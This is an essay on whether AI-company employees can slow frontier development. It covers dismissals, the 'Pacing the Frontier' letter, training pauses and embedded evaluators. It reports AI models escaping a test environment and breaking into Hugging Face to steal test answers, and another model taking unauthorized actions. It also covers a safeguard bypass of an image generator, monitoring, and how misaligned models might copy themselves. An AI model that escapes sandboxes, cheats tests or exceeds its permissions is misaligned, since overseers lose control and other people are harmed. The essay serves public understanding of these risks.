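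These accounts don't settle whether the dismissals were justified. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and they make it hard for either side to prove what somebody said. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing more about its models. But its staff cannot check that evidence, so they may become more cautious even if the dismissals were justified. Part of the dispute may also be about what counts as sensitive, since a researcher and a security officer can disagree about whether the same edited document still does.

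SB 53 would probably give the three researchers little help if the dispute is only about their contacts with outsiders. The law may well have covered their jobs, but neither METR nor Greenblatt is among the recipients it lists. They would have a stronger case if they could show that a warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk contributed to their dismissal.

Other dismissals at AI companies have led to similar disputes. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, though The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that nobody knew what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. It said she had discriminated against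 a male colleague, a claim she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In June a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI sued the company, alleging it fired him for repeatedly raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok, Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an employer's reason in such disputes is genuine or a pretext, and an employer may have both.

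*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29 letter in which twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

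At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which is evidence that better monitoring would have mattered.

The lawmakers asked for answers by November 13, including what the three researchers had shared and with whom. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and individual members of Congress cannot compel one.

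## Have employees of AI companies slowed anything?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back the training of new models in the second half of 2026, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in favor of being able to slow development. Senior people at both companies also signed it, so it is hard to tell whether the staff influenced their leaders or already agreed with them. Most earlier disputes are easier to judge, because employees asked for a delay and managers refused.

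### Warnings at Google and Microsoft

Google built its chatbot Bard in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The *New York Times* reported in April 2023 that two employees who reviewed Google's AI products had recommended against releasing Bard the month before, because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment.

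Google opened Bard to the public that month. It said it had released the chatbot only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate, so the reviewers may have affected the form of the release, but they did not prevent it.

Google's managers had declined to release earlier chatbots, partly on safety grounds. Two of the engineers who built them wanted to move faster and left in 2021 to start their own company.

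Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported that he could get around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualized images in response to innocent requests, so in March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, asking the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards.

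CNBC published Jones's findings, and within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used. This was more visible change than three months of internal reports had produced, but Microsoft kept the tool available. Both companies said the method he first reported did not get past their filters.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

The largest revolt by an AI company's staff was in support of its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and he returned within five days. The threat was credible because nearly everyone joined in and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at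 about $86 billion. The board had not cited a dangerous project as its reason, but it was the only body inside the company that could overrule the executives, and the employees forced it to reverse its decision.

Six months later, members of OpenAI's safety staff wanted more time to test a new model, GPT-4o. The company had already chosen a launch date in May 2024, and the testers squeezed their checks for catastrophic risks into about a week. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. One member of the testing team told the newspaper that the company was rethinking the process, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days for work that had once taken months.

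Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-4o. They had led a team that studied how to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough of it, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, and the decision was still causing controversy when current and former staff published their "Right to Warn" letter in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

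OpenAI set up a board safety committee within two weeks of the resignations, but there is no public sign that the resignations delayed a model. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. Both signed the 2026 letter.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. A week later, employees of several rival companies published "Pacing the Frontier".

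The letter is only a few sentences long. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

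They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Most of the signatures came on the first day. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved late on July 28, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the next day. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports more than 1,290, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 at the start of August.

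Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on July 28 with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219, apparently DeepMind alone | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is too high because it includes some signers who work outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Meta had 62 signers on the first day. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, seems to have signed. In 2018, nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's staff signed the letter against Project Maven. Only Anthropic's employees signed at a higher rate this time.

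The signatories listed first are much more senior than those on the Maven letter. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did its chief research officer and head of safety, Meta's chief scientist, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, is among the leaders listed first.

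Nearly a quarter of the signers on July 28 were anonymous. Their reasons are unknown, but some may have worried about their careers even though their executives had signed. Jasmine Wang, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed from its safety team that October, had signed by name.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Managers and staff were both asking a third party for help, unlike in the Maven dispute, when Google's employees opposed their managers.

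### Why the signers asked the government for an option

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, and both would be better off if both slowed down than if both raced. Whatever one company does, the other gains by racing, because it either gets ahead or avoids falling behind, so both race. An agreement to slow down helps only if each company can check that the other is keeping it and there is a penalty for cheating.

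Some signers described a problem easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in every laboratory, in China as well as the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. That would be true if each company preferred to slow down as long as its rivals did. Companies would then need only reassurance about their rivals, and a public list of signers from competing companies provides some. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would do better by continuing even if its rivals slowed down, so they would also need inspections and penalties.

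Governments can remove some obstacles to slowing AI development that companies cannot. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought American companies might coordinate fairly easily, and worried more about an arms race with China. Only governments could negotiate an end to such a race.

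Asking for an option also allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign. The Decoder pointed out this disagreement. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet. David Clyde, who works on the early stages of training at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that trying to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan prepared in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

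Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows it needs changing. Sawyer's reasoning offers a partial way around this, because people can prepare ways to slow down before they know whether they will want to use them.

### Was the letter too weak?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to build superhuman AI, called the letter progress but accused the signers of "softpedaling". He said some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20 percent and others at 90 percent or more. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight they mentioned could contain self-improving machines.

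Soares applied the burden of proof that NASA normally placed on its contractors, under which doubt is a reason to wait. The signers did not change who bore the burden of proof, since AI development would continue unless somebody later decided to slow it.

Mowshowitz shared some of these complaints but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop." Leo Szilard had made a similar compromise in July 1945, when he toned down his petition to win over the chemists.

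A reader of Mowshowitz's post raised a more practical objection. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on the employees' own managers, as at OpenAI in November 2023, but this one was meant to change US policy. Physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had tried that and had little influence. The comparison with the physicists is a good one. The biologists of 1974 did better with a public letter, but they could carry out much of their request themselves. The AI employees asked for something only governments could provide, and they kept working in the meantime.

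### Did the letter serve the companies?

A general slowdown could help the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this suspicion about Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The same suspicion applies to the letter, especially since OpenAI helped write it. Endorsing it also required no immediate sacrifice from the companies.

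Among the signers, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave only a "conflicted endorsement", citing opposition to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, wrote that many plans for a slowdown would put AI under the control of a few people, and that a plan invented in a crisis would probably be bad. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation because she thought voluntary promises were not enough.

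Their answers make it hard to believe that the signers as a group were trying to protect their employers' profits. But the signers do not control what their companies' lobbyists ask for when Congress writes the rules.

### Washington's response

The US government was already slowing some releases when the letter appeared. Nolan reports that in the previous two months, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. These restrictions kept finished models from customers for longer than any employee protest had, but they did not stop the companies from training new ones.

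Altman said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot, but he could not carry out that threat alone. By mid-August the federal government also had a voluntary process for reviewing new models but had not published its details. None of this amounted to the international effort the signers had requested.

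### OpenAI's pause

The companies themselves announced three interruptions to their model training between August and November. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Company and date of announcement | What it held back | Length | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
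| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be a critical hacking risk |
| Anthropic, around the start of September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no specific incident behind it |

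Some people in the industry credited the letter for the first two. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, posted "Pacing the frontier success story?"

The timing suggests that the break-in mattered more than the letter at OpenAI. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use the internet. By July 30, two days after the letter, Altman had said publicly that the break-in had forced the company to pause training. In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in and Astra and did not mention the letter.

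The executives had reportedly set aside employees' warnings about monitoring. They acted only after a model broke into another company. Thiokol and Boeing also changed their designs only after fatal accidents, though nobody died in the break-in.

Employees may still have influenced how long the pause lasted. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety. If Freedman is right, the possibility of more departures contributed to the pause without anyone having to threaten to leave. But he was judging from outside the company, and Axios does not report why the four left.

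The pause also interrupted less than one might expect. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. In a July comment on the letter, Grace Atwood of Anthropic had complained that safety gets a moment's attention before the industry goes "right back to the race".

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the two weeks did. The company estimated that monitoring a model uses about a fifth as much computing power as running it, and it will need that extra power for as long as it keeps the monitors on. In August many of its research runs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

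### Anthropic's two delays

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as long as it followed them. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers.

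Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by every leading company, instead of each deciding for itself.

Anthropic's second delay was larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to safety projects.

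There is better evidence that the letter influenced this decision than that it influenced OpenAI. When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it mentioned that some of its leaders and many of its employees had signed the letter, and it promised to explain how it would help slow the whole industry. Amodei's first essay followed within two weeks. Nicholas Joseph, who signed the letter, leads pretraining, which Anthropic later postponed.

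But Anthropic's leaders did not need their staff to persuade them that a slowdown might be necessary. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the letter, the company had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Amodei signed the letter himself. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. The decision to delay was his, and nothing public shows that employees asked for this particular delay or that he would have refused without them. Their support probably made it easier, since a chief executive who postpones a model against the wishes of the people building it may lose them to a competitor.

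Outsiders were also pressing Anthropic. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, had become increasingly critical of it. The signers had written that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. A company can evidently postpone one model by six weeks without alarming its investors.

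A delay that short may not achieve much, since Anthropic's rivals can keep training in the meantime. Its value depends largely on how much the employees who moved to safety projects can improve the next model's safety.

Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. But he wants the law to bar companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless their safety has improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This proposal goes further than the letter he signed in July, and Congress would have to agree to it.

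## Do AI company employees still have the power to stop work?

Dario Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next model in November 2026 because he runs the company. Employees without his authority need another source of power. In 2018, nine Google cloud engineers had power because they withheld work the company needed. Thiokol had power over the Challenger launch because NASA wanted its signature first. Cleanup workers at Hanford are allowed to halt a dangerous job, and Frances Haugen took her documents to people who had power over Facebook.

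In late 2026, AI is taking over much of the labor that employees at frontier AI companies could withhold, and dangers can arise long before anyone has to approve a release. Executives and boards hold most of the formal authority to stop work. Outside help is the only source of power that has clearly grown, because independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though both companies limit what the evaluators can publish.

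### How much of the work does AI do?

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, Infobae reported. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code is only part of the work. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

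METR made a more independent estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

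Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, Decrypt reported. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the laboratory with Demis Hassabis as chairman, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

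DeepMind's figures show why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much power engineers have lost. An engineer who writes no code may still decide what to build and judge whether it works, and the work may stop if that engineer does.

### Does automation weaken a refusal to work?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an extreme version of the problem. People who seize a country have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a small group of leaders would no longer need that cooperation. A disputed training run is much less serious than a coup, but managers gain power in the same way when they can replace employees who object.

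AI could weaken employees' power to stop work without replacing all of them. Suppose a project needs ten engineers to finish on time and four refuse to work on it. Without AI, the other six would finish late. If AI doubles what each of them can do, they can do the work of twelve. In 2018, nine engineers refused to build Google's air gap. Today, a few willing colleagues with many AI agents might be able to build much of it without them.

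However, rival companies have AI too. A company that loses four of its ten engineers may work faster than it did last year and still fall behind a competitor that kept all ten. Managers who care mainly about staying ahead of competitors would have reason to take the refusal seriously.

Some researchers may even become harder to replace for a while. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and somebody still has to decide which tasks are worth specifying and notice when an impressive result is wrong. If AI speeds up everything else, more of the company's work will depend on the people making those judgments. There would then be more reason to accept Alex Turner's view that Google depends on a few of its best researchers.

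A small group can also agree to refuse work more easily than thousands of people can. But the company then has fewer people to win back, and it can offer each of them a lot of money. Many of the hardest people to replace are also executives or large shareholders. Several such people signed "Pacing the Frontier", so not all of them oppose slowing down, but they have less reason than junior employees to confront management because they are part of it.

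This advantage may not last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR as having seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If this acceleration leads to RSI (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), a joint refusal that could delay a model in 2026 might not delay one a few years later.

Automation also affects the people whose job is to look for problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. An AI reviewer may find mistakes that people miss, but a company that relied mainly on AI for this work would have fewer employees who knew enough to raise concerns that managers did not want to hear, as human reviewers did at Boeing and Google.

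### What would an engineer refuse to approve?

It is harder to say which decision an engineer at an AI company should oppose than it was in some earlier cases, because the company trains many experimental models, uses some of them internally and then releases new versions every few months. Allan McDonald knew what he was refusing to sign on the night before the Challenger launch, and Google's staff could name the contract they wanted the company to drop.

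Release is the most visible point at which employees could stop a model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late. During internal use, a misaligned model might, for example, run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, a former nonprofit that is now a company, tests AI for deceptive behavior. It points out that testing the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. An engineer who refused to approve the finished model would not have prevented the break-in either.

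Companies do make earlier decisions that someone could oppose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal use, and release to customers. The company confines models to isolated test environments during research and watches their behavior closely during internal use. Anthropic reviews a model before starting to use it internally. An engineer could object at any of these points, or before a large training run starts.

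Between those points, a model can become more dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when a model has passed a limit. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

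Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An employee who wanted to raise the alarm would have been arguing about the difference between 1.97 and 2. Boeing's engineers faced a similar difficulty when a meeting about MCAS found "no real requirement violation".

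Continuous development can help people who object. Engineers can usually resume a training run from a saved copy, so a short pause mostly just delays the work and leaves computers idle. Somebody who loses an argument about one model can also raise it again when the next one is ready. But Thiokol's engineers had no second chance to save Challenger's crew, and an AI company might not get one either if a model escaped and caused serious harm.

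### Who can halt training or release?

Each of the three largest American developers has published a safety framework, with rules for which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about whether to proceed. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left those decisions to the company's governance bodies.

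Those versions gave engineers ways to contribute evidence and advice, but no general right to halt a training run. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest authority to stop work. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed the release. That power is most useful against dangers that begin when a model is released.

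Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic, which calls its policy voluntary, put three new versions into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but a rule that an employee relies on may change within months. California's SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring large developers to follow the framework they have published and to explain any important change.

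Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting breaches of its framework and protecting employees who report them. Such a policy helps most when somebody can point to a broken rule, a limit that Boeing's authorized employees also faced.

A Toyota line worker can pull the andon cord to stop the line without identifying a broken rule. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for investigating serious alarms also makes stopping the default, but automated monitors raise those alarms. An engineer worried about something the monitors do not detect still has to persuade a manager to stop work.

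A team leader on a production line can often fix a loose part in a minute and restart the line, but if an engineer thinks an AI model is becoming too capable to control, there may be no quick repair after which everyone agrees to continue.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to depend heavily on a company's permission to speak. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with them. Evaluators had to get written approval before publishing their work, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential.

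In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies described the access as "employee-like". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators could instead examine the information and share their conclusions.

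Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

METR's first assessment under this arrangement took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen staff members and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

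METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about a lot of the evidence, much as Google's staff had to trust executives about Dragonfly. METR, unlike those executives, does not work for the company, and it was free to disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it.

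METR, an independent organization, publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the early-warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who published the same opinion without permission would have risked dismissal.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organizations but judged that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

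| Organization | What it examines at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
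| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

The most detailed public terms for an embedded assessment are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce may publicly explain what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

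Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo had argued that some of the most serious dangers arise with these models, so the public may not hear some of the most important warnings. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee has the authority to halt a release, but the terms do not give Transluce that authority.

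OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could exploit. It does more harm when evaluators find that a company should not be training a model at all, because training may continue in the meantime.

### Can employees talk to the evaluators?

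An evaluator is most useful to a worried employee if they can speak privately. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

If someone outside the group of employees OpenAI has approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

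An employee might reasonably hesitate to use this route, especially after the disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, six weeks before the program began. A rule requiring assessors to report any unapproved contact to the company would discourage anyone who wanted to remain anonymous.

Even when OpenAI allows a conversation with an employee, Apollo cannot publish what the employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumors and mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the arrangement.

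## Should insiders be able to stop a project?

The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI can examine and criticize a model, but neither they nor most of the people who build it can halt it. There are serious arguments against giving somebody close to the work that power, even though Challenger and the 737 MAX seem to show the need for it.

### The case against

The well-known cases cannot show how often insiders are right, because people remember the warnings that proved correct. Roger Boisjoly is famous because Challenger broke apart, while hardly anyone has heard of engineers who objected just as strongly to a launch that went well. When managers cancel a project because of a warning, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened.

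The atomic bomb project also had a false alarm. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon showed that this was almost impossible, and the work continued. Teller was right to ask, since the question was important and took little work to check. But if he could have halted the whole project until he was satisfied, the delay might have done great harm during a war with Germany.

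Delay can also kill people. If a good drug reaches patients a year late, some of them die in the meantime, but nobody can say which ones it would have saved, whereas the people killed by a harmful drug can be identified. Arthur Compton made a similar argument during the war when he complained that the Franck Report ignored the lives a quicker victory would save.

Another objection to letting insiders stop a project is that nobody elected them. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 were experts on physics, but renouncing a weapon that the enemy might build was a political decision, and Truman answered to the voters. If eight scientists could have overruled him, eight scientists who wanted a weapon could also overrule a president who didn't. This objection is much weaker inside a company, because nobody elected the managers of Thiokol or OceanGate either. It hardly applies to an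 engineer who tells Congress about a hidden fault, since that helps elected officials decide.

If a careful organization stops a project, a careless one may take it over. Other suppliers took over Google's part of Project Maven, for example. If only the most cautious company in an industry lets its staff halt projects, most of the projects they halt will be ones that were already being run the most carefully.

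### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people can cause trouble if each is free to act alone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagined a group in which any member could take a step that affected all the others, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If everyone follows their own judgment, the step happens too often, because only one person has to think it is a good idea. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than every other bidder did and so may have paid too much.

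The power to stop a project has the same flaw. Suppose that any one of ten insiders can stop a harmless project, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so someone stops the project about 40 percent of the time. If six of the ten must agree, the chance of a wrongful stop falls to about 1 in 360,000.

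That seems to favor a majority vote, but the same rule also has to catch dangerous projects, and dangers are often hard to see. Suppose each insider has only a 30 percent chance of recognizing a real one:

| Insiders who must agree, out of ten | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 62% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

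Requiring two people instead of one to stop a project prevents most of the false alarms and gives up fairly little protection. Requiring six prevents nearly all of them but lets almost every dangerous project through. The best number depends on the percentages one assumes, but requiring a majority works poorly wherever few people can see the danger. Boeing's records show one engineer questioning MCAS's single sensor, so even a rule of two might have failed there.

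These figures assume that the insiders make their mistakes independently, but real colleagues read the same reports and attend the same meetings. In the extreme case, all ten rely on a single test that has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a danger. A harmless project then stops 5 percent of the time, whether the rule requires one objector or six. When errors are shared, a lone veto stops fewer harmless projects than the table suggests, and a majority is less reliable. No rule can stop a dangerous project if everybody trusts a test that misses the danger, because nobody will object.

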